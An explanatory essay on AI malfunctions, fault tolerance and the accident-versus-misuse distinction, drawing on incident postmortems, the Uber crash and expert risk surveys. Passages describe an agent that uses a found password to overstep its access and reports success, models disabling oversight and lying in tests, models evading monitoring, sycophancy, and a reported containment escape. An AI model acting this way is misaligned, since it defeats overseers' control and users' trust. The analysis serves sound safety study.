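# Malfunction and Fault Tolerance in Highly Capable AI Systems

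## What counts as a malfunction

A malfunction in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is harmful or wrong behaviour that neither the system's developer nor its user intended. A medical chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose has malfunctioned. A chatbot that writes convincing emails for a fraudster is an example of misuse, the deliberate use of a working system to cause harm. Many writers call malfunctions accidents, but some researchers reject that label.

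Aircraft, reactors, railway signals and computers all contain parts that break, so their designers aim for fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working, or to stop safely, when a part is faulty. To apply their methods to AI, engineers first have to know what counts as a faulty part in a system that nobody programmed line by line.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the highly capable systems now in use have a large language model at their core. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.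 According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from checking the answer in mathematics or programming, but for tone or helpfulness it usually comes from people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer the raters will prefer. Its predictions serve as the score. This is reinforcement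 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. A model on its own only produces output such as text, so developers surround it with software that treats some of that output as commands, such as "run this program" or "open this page". The software carries out each command and returns the result to the model as new input, and this loop continues until the task is done. A person may not look at anything until the end.

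### From fault to error to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three computer engineering terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or whatever investigators judge the cause to be.

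Neither step in this chain is certain. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it. An error can disappear before anyone outside the system notices, because new data overwrite it or a spare component compensates for it. The chain also repeats at larger scales, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system around it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a defect that shows the whole sequence. Claude, the company's language model, writes by picking each token at random from a list of likely candidates. Assembling that list across many chips is slow, so the engineers used a fast approximate procedure. The fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code into chip instructions. The bug sometimes made the procedure return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch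 sizes.

In December 2024 the engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround, not knowing that it also hid the deeper bug. In late August 2025 they shipped a rewrite that they thought fixed the root cause and removed the workaround, which activated the dormant fault. The error was a candidate list missing its most likely token, and the failure was a worse reply, which users began to complain about. Many errors didn't lead to failures because Claude often recovers from an isolated slip, which is part of the reason the company's own tests missed the problem.

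### Where a fault can sit

A defective chip can return a wrong number without raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes how small errors of this kind can disturb the weights during training runs that use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports tests on two small language models in which some errors faded as training continued, while others biased later updates and did lasting damage. The errors with the largest initial effect were not necessarily the most harmful. Replacing the chip does not repair the damage, because the error has already changed the weights.

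Serving software, the code that runs a finished model for its users, can go wrong even when the model's weights are sound. The compiler bug was one example. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another, in the company's programming agent. In March 2026, engineers shipped a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools.

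Sometimes the fault is in the training data or the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it wrote that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, but for an "AI personality bug".

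A specification, the description of what a system is for and how it should behave, can be faulty too. In early March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. The change worked as intended, but users reported that the product felt less intelligent, and a month later the company reversed it, calling it the wrong tradeoff. Avižienis and colleagues classify such mistakes as deliberate, non-malicious faults, which come from bad decisions and which people often recognise as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

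An operator's instructions can also make a model perform worse. The operator is whoever sets a model up for some purpose, usually by writing a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's messages. In April 2026 Anthropic, as the operator of its own model, told Claude Code to keep the text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after release. A limit on message length would not affect a conventional program's calculations, but a language model does part of its work in the text it writes, so a rule about style can make it worse at programming.

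### Malfunction without a complete specification

Engineers can identify a failure in a bridge or a pump by comparing its behaviour with a written specification. Even in ordinary computing, this is not enough, because the specification may itself be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues therefore define failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do. Under this definition, failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may need human judgment to identify. Avižienis and colleagues mention "malfunction" only in passing, for a particular class of failure.

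In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish dysfunction, where an object does not do what it is for, from misfunction, where it may do its job but also has unwanted side effects. They argue that software cannot dysfunction at all. If a programmer writes a sum instead of a product in a program meant to calculate factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), every copy will add the numbers correctly, as designed. The mistake is the designer's. A screwdriver, by contrast, can snap while the rest of its batch stays sound.

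de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument needs an engineer with complete control over a self-contained program, and that no such engineer exists. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and many people and services take part in running it, so its performance can degrade without a hardware failure or a design error.

Their reply seems right to me for ordinary software, and a learned model strengthens it.

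The developers of a language model choose its data, its rewards and its surrounding software, and an optimisation algorithm sets the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour, anticipate particular failures or show that those failures will not occur. A malfunction has to be defined as a departure from what people intended. The model always computes exactly what its weights dictate, so if the weights were the standard, it would never malfunction, even when its output led to a patient receiving the wrong dose.

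Nobody has written down in full what a system that answers almost any question is intended to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research priorities, reflects this problem in its layout, with one section on defining a system's purpose and a separate one on assessing whether the system works as specified, which can only be done once the purpose is defined.

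Whether a behaviour counts as a malfunction also depends on whose intentions are considered. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its "developer or user" intended. Read literally, this includes a model's refusal to help a user build a weapon, because the user wanted help. Counting only behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended excludes such refusals, since the developer intended them.

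### Three cases

An invented citation is the easiest case to classify. A lawyer asks a model for precedents, and the model supplies a case that does not exist. Bengio and colleagues list this among documented failures, along with an invented discount fare for bereaved passengers. Neither the developer nor the user wanted the false citation, so it is a malfunction, even though the model did something close to what pre-training rewards, which is producing likely text. The law firm is a larger system that includes the model as a component, so the false citation is a fault within the firm. It becomes the firm's failure only if nobody looks up the case before filing.

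Flattery is harder to classify, but it counts as a malfunction, with the fault in the reward. Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with them, and training therefore produces a model that praises a bad business plan. The model is working as the reward measures it, and the user may even enjoy the answer. But the praise defeats the purpose of both the user, who asked for an assessment, and the developer, who used ratings as a stand-in for good answers.

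Researchers disagree about whether ratings are the main source of flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how the reward model learns a rule of thumb that agreement is good, and how optimisation against that reward then amplifies agreement, including agreement with false premises. Mathematically, this amplification occurs when flattering answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the model gives before optimisation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured flattery at successive stages of training in several openly available models and found that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with preferences playing a secondary role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in three collections of human ratings the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest margins often occurred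 where agreement was appropriate.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a tendency can begin in pre-training and then grow under a badly chosen reward. They do weaken the simple explanation that raters teach an honest model to flatter. They also show that people can agree that something is a failure and still disagree about where the fault lies.

The third case is an agent that exceeds its permissions in order to finish a task. For example, a programming agent is given access to only one folder, but a test keeps failing because of a setting in a shared database. The agent finds a password in a file, uses it to change the setting, and reports success. The agent has malfunctioned even though the test now passes as the user wanted, because the user intended the limit on access as much as the goal. A measure that counts only finished tasks would record this malfunction as a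 success.

It is harder to say whether a system has malfunctioned if its instructions were reckless. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction is partly at fault. But few people who say "at all costs" mean to permit deception, and a system that takes the phrase so literally has departed from what they intended.

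The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues covers the case where a human operator knowingly breaks an operating procedure to get past an unforeseen situation, without realising the damage that may follow. The taxonomy places this operator outside the machine, but an AI agent now does the operator's work from inside it.

### Unreliability and loss of control under one heading

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread adoption on society, such as changes in the labour market. Malfunctions include two very different problems. The first is unreliability, which includes false information, flawed code, bad medical advice and agents that misuse their tools. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult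 or impossible.

There is good reason to group loss of control with reliability problems. Misalignment, a system's consistent pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, makes loss of control more likely, and it can grow from ordinary training faults. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent failed on an unfamiliar input, as happens in many other reliability problems, and it also competently pursued the wrong goal.

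The argument against grouping invented facts with loss of control is that the two problems can move in opposite directions as systems improve. Invented facts have generally become less common, but early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that training rewards by mistake. The loss-of-control scenarios also require a system that plans well over long periods and evades oversight, which would make it highly competent at something nobody wanted. The two problems also need different defences. A corrupted number does not adapt to the program that checks for it, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that penalising a model for evading oversight can produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead. The shared heading makes sense because nobody intended the harm in either case, but it is a poor guide for designing safeguards.

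Unreliability and loss of control also differ in how well anyone can estimate them, so it helps to distinguish a hazard from a risk. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Letting an agent delete files is a hazard. If the agent deletes the wrong file in one task out of 10,000 and a company gives it 1,000 tasks a day, the company can expect a wrong deletion about every ten days. With good backups, each one takes a few minutes to fix, but without them, a single deletion might destroy the company's accounts. The hazard and the probability are the same in both cases, but the risk is far greater without backups.

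Nobody can calculate the risk of loss of control from how often it has happened, because there is no record of past cases. Researchers can describe the hazard in some detail, including the capabilities and access a system would need, but experts' views on its likelihood range from implausible to likely enough to warrant attention now.

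## The distinction between accident and misuse

Whether something is a malfunction depends on what people intended, and so does the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this division as a prevailing approach in the field. Harm counts as misuse if the people who built or ran the system wanted it, and as an accident if they didn't. For example, if a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits another vehicle, the crash is an accident because those people didn't want it to happen.

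### Misalignment as an industrial accident

A misaligned system is harder to classify because it competently pursues some aim and does harm along the way. But its developers didn't want that harm, so judged by human intention, the harm is an accident. The online post *Proposal* recommends calling it one and comparing such a disaster to an industrial accident with heavy machinery. One reason is that people who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume that some villain would order it to, whereas everybody knows that a machine can injure its operator without anyone intending it. The comparison also sets a standard of care, because society doesn't let a factory run dangerous machinery just because the owner means well or one expert has a brilliant safety plan. One reader objected that a hostile and intelligent system is more like an enemy in a war.

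Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, restated the distinction in the discussion under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. In his version, an AI does something terrible in both cases, and the difference is whether its developers intended it. Bensinger conceded that "accident" may be a poor word, mainly because it sounds minor and people also use it for a broken plate, but he thought the two concepts were very natural.

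### Harm without a culprit or a breakdown

Harm can also occur when nobody intends it and nothing malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which, according to one prominent interpretation, helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

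AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If one state's AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to track another state's missile submarines, the second state would fear losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it would then be under pressure to strike first, even if its leaders wanted only to defend themselves and no AI system took part in the fighting.

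Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish a structural perspective on risk from the accident and misuse perspectives by asking what would have prevented the harm. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and stopping one criminal might have prevented misuse, but changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

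*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a case that fits every category. Bob's business will struggle unless he buys an AI strategist, which would make it thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The resulting disaster is misuse by Bob, who chose it knowingly. It is also misalignment, because the outcome satisfies the AI systems' aims, and it may be an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob.

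The post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written in collaboration with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, defends the older categories by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category. Competitive pressure can lead a company to skimp on testing and cause an accident, or to publish a model that criminals then misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. However, the post accepts that some cases, including the nuclear one, need not involve malice or incompetence. Accident and misuse can therefore describe the last step before many harms, but they do not cover every case.

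### Whether "accident" excuses the developer

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks most of the risk to humanity's survival is structural, and also objects to what the words "accident" and "misuse" suggest. "Accident" suggests something unpredictable, but Krueger expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly, accepting a known risk for a large personal benefit. Krueger also thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, as the word "misuse" might suggest.

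Several people replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse those responsible. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the president's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that it is "structural" that makes it sound as though nobody was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

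Some evidence supports Krueger. Olivier Coutu, another participant, noted that road safety specialists have been abandoning "accident" because it suggests that no one is to blame. But Bensinger pointed out that researchers who don't feel reckless at work will assume that a replacement such as "recklessness risk" doesn't apply to them.

Much of this disagreement is about connotations. Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options, and Byrnes agreed. For example, if two countries each order an AI to win a war and the crossfire kills everyone, the systems did what their owners asked, and neither owner need have been malicious. Most of the remaining dispute goes away once the cause of a harm is separated from the blame for it. Calling something a malfunction only partly explains the cause and doesn't settle who is to blame.

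### When misuse means giving an order

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, gave another argument against the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person who misuses a tool has to do most of the work, whereas a person who misuses an agent tells it to do something harmful and the agent then acts alone. From then on, its behavior would look much the same as that of an agent that pursued the same harm because of a training fault.

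The defences overlap too, according to Ngo. Monitoring users for bad requests takes much of the same equipment as monitoring agents for bad actions. Detecting a model that will abandon its good behaviour in some future situation is similar to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted by an attacker. A secret message that one AI uses to make another misbehave is technically much like a jailbreak, an input that a person uses to make a model ignore its safety training. Ngo proposed a single category, the "misaligned coalition", meaning any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. It often doesn't matter who is in charge of the group, but it may matter more whether the group is a handful of terrorists or a national military. This is because making models openly available could help terrorists, but could also help others defend themselves against a state that would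 have the models anyway.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep the distinction between accident and misuse. It sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defences against bad people differ greatly from defences against bad AI systems. A company can vet its customers, suspend their accounts and stop thieves from copying a model's weights. These measures don't correct a model whose training rewarded the wrong thing; that requires better supervision during training.

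Reducing the risk of accidents can increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some approaches could in principle avoid this. For example, a model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is safer when the user means well but more dangerous when the user wants to cause harm. Putting accidents and misuse in a single category would hide this trade-off.

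Ngo is persuasive about monitoring, and Shah and colleagues themselves borrow from computer security when they treat a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider. But Ngo's argument merges only misuse and misalignment. A chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose isn't part of a coalition or trying to grab anything, so ordinary malfunctions remain a separate problem.

### Three hard cases

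**A developer ships a system with a known defect.** The developer didn't want anyone to get hurt, so under a strict division by intention this is an accident, which seems too kind. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing a scale from the law. Here it is applied to a company whose medical chatbot sometimes gives wrong doses:

| Legal term | What the company wanted or knew |
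|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted patients to come to harm |
| Oblique intent | It knew that patients would come to harm, and released the chatbot for other reasons |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance of harm and took it |
| Negligence | It didn't know, but should have |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

Krueger and his critics disagree mostly about the three middle rows. Avižienis and colleagues offer a related solution from engineering, which is to ask separately whether the person who introduced a fault had a malicious objective, acted deliberately, and was competent. A company that ships a known defect to meet a deadline acts deliberately but without malice. The chatbot's wrong doses are still malfunctions, and the company may deserve punishment.

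If a would-be dictator's AI escapes control, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because what the dictator wanted doesn't matter if the AI won't do it, and the disaster would unfold like any other loss of control. That seems right about the disaster but incomplete about prevention, since keeping the dictator away from the system would also have worked. Shah and colleagues expect many real scenarios to mix accident and misuse, and they recommend combining the defences for each. However, their definition of misuse covers users who cause harm against the developer's intent, so it leaves out a dictator who is the developer.

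**A user's careless instruction causes harm.** A user tells an agent to free up space on a computer, and it deletes the only copies of the family photographs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, classes harm from users who "unknowingly misuse" a system as unintentional. Judged by intention, this is clearly an accident, despite the word "misuse". It is less clear where the fault lies. Most people would expect a human assistant to ask before deleting photographs, so the agent has probably malfunctioned. If the user had named the folder and confirmed the deletion, the fault would lie in the instruction. In both cases, a backup would have saved the photographs, but checking the user's identity would not have helped.

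### The Uber test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how incentives can contribute to an apparent accident. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but engineers had purposely turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

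The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two automatic braking systems. Volvo had built one into the car, and it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

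Uber's own software could also brake. But when it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The Los Angeles Times (2018), reporting on the preliminary findings, quoted the purpose as reducing "erratic vehicle behavior". If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

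The software's perception was faulty as well. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and it discarded the record of her earlier movement at each change. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one of those seconds. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to step in, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds.

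Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own automatic brake switched on and perfectly working sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility so that Volvo's brake could operate while Uber's software was driving.

Nobody intended Herzberg's death, so in that sense it was an accident, but someone may still have been reckless. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email that had warned top managers about frequent accidents involving the cars. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Commercial pressure may explain why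 Uber accepted the risk, but the investigators also identified specific faults that engineers can fix, and those faults would have been just as dangerous in a company with no competitors.

### Matching the defence to the danger

The distinction is most useful for choosing safeguards. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012), on the computers that run power grids, assigns software bugs, cost-driven design defects and distracted operators' errors to fault tolerance, and assigns attacks to a separate discipline. If two independent checks each miss one wrong drug dose in 100, together they miss about one in 10,000, because the second catches about 99 of every 100 that the first misses. But an attacker who finds an input that gets past both checks can use it every time. Redundancy, which means having more components than the job needs, therefore works much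 better against faults than against bad intent.

Restricting who can use a model helps prevent misuse but does little to prevent accidents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists customer identity checks and stronger model security among the measures against intentional harm, and analysis of the causes of failures among those against unintentional harm. Vetting may keep a model away from a terrorist, but a vetted doctor can still receive a wrong dose from it. Restricting what an agent can do helps prevent both accidents and misuse. An agent that cannot delete files will not delete them by mistake, on a criminal's orders or in pursuit of a misaligned aim.

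Misalignment counts as an accident, but a misaligned system might evade a safeguard as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues therefore use ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, only for mistakes, where there is no adversary. They plan for a misaligned model as they would for an untrustworthy employee, with monitoring and restricted access.

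## Whether accident or misuse is the larger danger

A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on vetting customers and how much on finding faults, so it matters whether misuse or accident is the larger danger. That depends on how often each happens and how much damage it does each time.

Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, and one in a million comes from someone trying to do serious harm. If one in 100,000 of the well-meant requests ends in a harmful mistake, there are about 10,000 accidents a day and 1,000 attempted attacks. Accidents would be ten times as common as attacks even if every attack succeeded, but misuse would do more harm overall if the average attack did more than ten times the damage of the average accident. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but the example shows why people who agree that accidents are more common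 can still disagree about which danger is larger.

### The case for misuse

Those who consider misuse the larger danger point out that an attacker can search for the worst outcome. For example, if a power grid has 1,000 circuit breakers and opening a particular three would black out a city, an attacker who has studied the grid will open those three.

Most attackers don't want the worst possible outcome. A ransomware gang wants a payment, and a fraudster wants victims who still have money. The few people who want mass harm have to break into a system first, but a malfunctioning agent may already have passwords its operator gave it.

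The next premise is that ordinary faults don't involve a search for a target. A faulty program that opened three breakers at random would have about one chance in 166 million of picking the dangerous set. But software that controls a grid doesn't choose breakers at random. It works mostly with the important ones, and a program with an inaccurate estimate of the load might open exactly those that carry the most power. Faults are still less dangerous than attacks in this respect, but by much less than the calculation suggests.

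The last premise is that AI gives dangerous abilities to more people. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind a large survey of AI risks, told Burnham that people who could not hack before may now be able to do some hacking, and that existing hackers may work faster or better. He also pointed out that most modern infrastructure depends on software, and that coding is among the fastest-growing AI abilities.

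AI could make misuse much more dangerous by giving more people the skill to cause mass harm. If one person in a million wants to cause such harm, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in 100,000 has the skill, and skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would be 80.

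However, skill is only one of the barriers. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and enough time to work undetected, and a chatbot supplies none of these. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Both points are weaker for cyberattacks, because the attacker needs little more than a computer and many organisations are slow to repair their old software.

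### The case for accidents

One argument that accidents are the larger danger is that well-meaning users are so numerous. Almost everyone who asks a model for medical advice wants to get better, and almost every company that gives an agent access to its database wants the data kept intact. Any of these uses can go wrong. The objection is that most of the resulting mistakes are small, and people can correct many of them. A thousand wrong restaurant recommendations do less harm than one poisoned water supply. A large number of accidents therefore proves little unless some of them happen where a mistake can cause serious harm.

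Faults also repeat across copies. A doctor who misremembers a drug interaction endangers their own patients, but if 5,000 hospitals use the same model and it has the interaction wrong, patients in all of them are in danger at once, and no hospital's results look unusual next to the others. However, the developer can repair every copy with one update once somebody finds the fault, and the copies all fail only if they receive similar inputs. Identical copies also help attackers, since an input that defeats one copy's safety training will probably defeat the rest.

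The most serious premise is that a misaligned system may itself search for harmful means. If harm would serve its aim, it could look for the three dangerous breakers as a human attacker would. There is at least some reason to take this seriously. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People normally expect that kind of intrusion from human hackers.

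The objection is that a breach is far from a catastrophe, and that an agent can break a rule to finish a task without having any lasting aim of its own.

The main reason to fear misuse more than accidents is that attackers, unlike faults, search for weaknesses. If misaligned systems also do so, that reason no longer distinguishes misuse from accidents, and the comparison depends on how likely capable systems are to be misaligned and how many capable people are malicious.

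### What 272 experts estimated

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 AI safety and governance researchers about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The respondents did not agree that any one scenario was much more likely than the others. They had in mind systems far less capable than today's, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. This one recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

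The experts rated 24 risks, but each person rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for the risks that matter most here:

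| Risk | Does anyone intend the harm? | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 21.0% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Sometimes | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | No | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | No | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | No | Over 5% | 5–10% |

"Lack of capability or robustness," the risk closest to ordinary unreliability, was not among the five risks with the highest average severity. The ranges in the table follow from two of the study's findings. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five risks, none of them in the last three rows, stayed above 10%.

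The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is four points higher than the one for misalignment, but this is weak evidence that misuse is the larger danger. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which easily includes the figure for misalignment. The two estimates also came from different people, 84 experts who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and 125 who claimed knowledge of misalignment. The gap between weapons and ordinary unreliability is probably real, at least as a description of what these experts believed.

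The class called "dangerous capabilities" doesn't show whether accident or misuse is the larger danger. It covers systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking, and its definition includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. It groups risks by what the AI can do, while the distinction between accident and misuse depends on what people intended. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs both in this class and under weapons. One expert used the class for casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, which are deliberate harm. Adding the class's 21.5% to the figure for misuse or accidents would therefore count some disasters twice and misclassify others.

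The misalignment class also has unclear boundaries. One expert's example was a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's live database while trying to finish a job, which many people would call unreliability. The expert thought this would cost a small company perhaps thousands of dollars, but the same mistake in a national database of air passengers would cause mayhem. Another expert expected many narrow systems with small misalignments over the next five years, and considered a single superintelligent system less likely.

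The study's scores for average severity were much closer, at 3.49 out of 5 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.44 for false information. The false information category covers systems that "inadvertently" mislead people, so it is mostly a malfunction. The experts apparently thought misuse was more likely to cause a catastrophe, while false information would more often cause substantial or severe harm short of one.

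### What "catastrophic" meant

Axios summarised the result as a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions". This is easy to misread, because an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost $100 billion, or led to something like a global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the study's data, the experts had to rate an outcome by the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would count.

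The experts were asked how likely a risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, so they may reasonably have added up many smaller losses instead of imagining a single disaster. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion in five years, though much of this is fraud, which the study treated separately, and not all of it involves AI.

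A reader commenting on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post about the study, raised a further problem with the baseline by asking whether the estimates would change much if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If not, AI may be present in everything that could go wrong without making it more likely. The study can't show whether this is so, because the experts were not asked to estimate the risk without AI. The problem seems worse for weapons and cyberattacks, which existed long before AI, than for misalignment, which did not.

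Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer the survey. These biases could inflate all the figures, but they would affect the comparison between accident and misuse only if they were stronger for one than the other. That could happen, because people can picture a bioweapon more easily than a chain of software errors.

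### Why a second survey put infrastructure errors near the top

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth survey in the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and its participants were AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

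LEAP asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and even odds of coming by 2035.

When LEAP asked what would cause the event, the most common answers were cyberattacks and accidental errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by a lower tier that included transport accidents and deliberate human weaponisation of AI.

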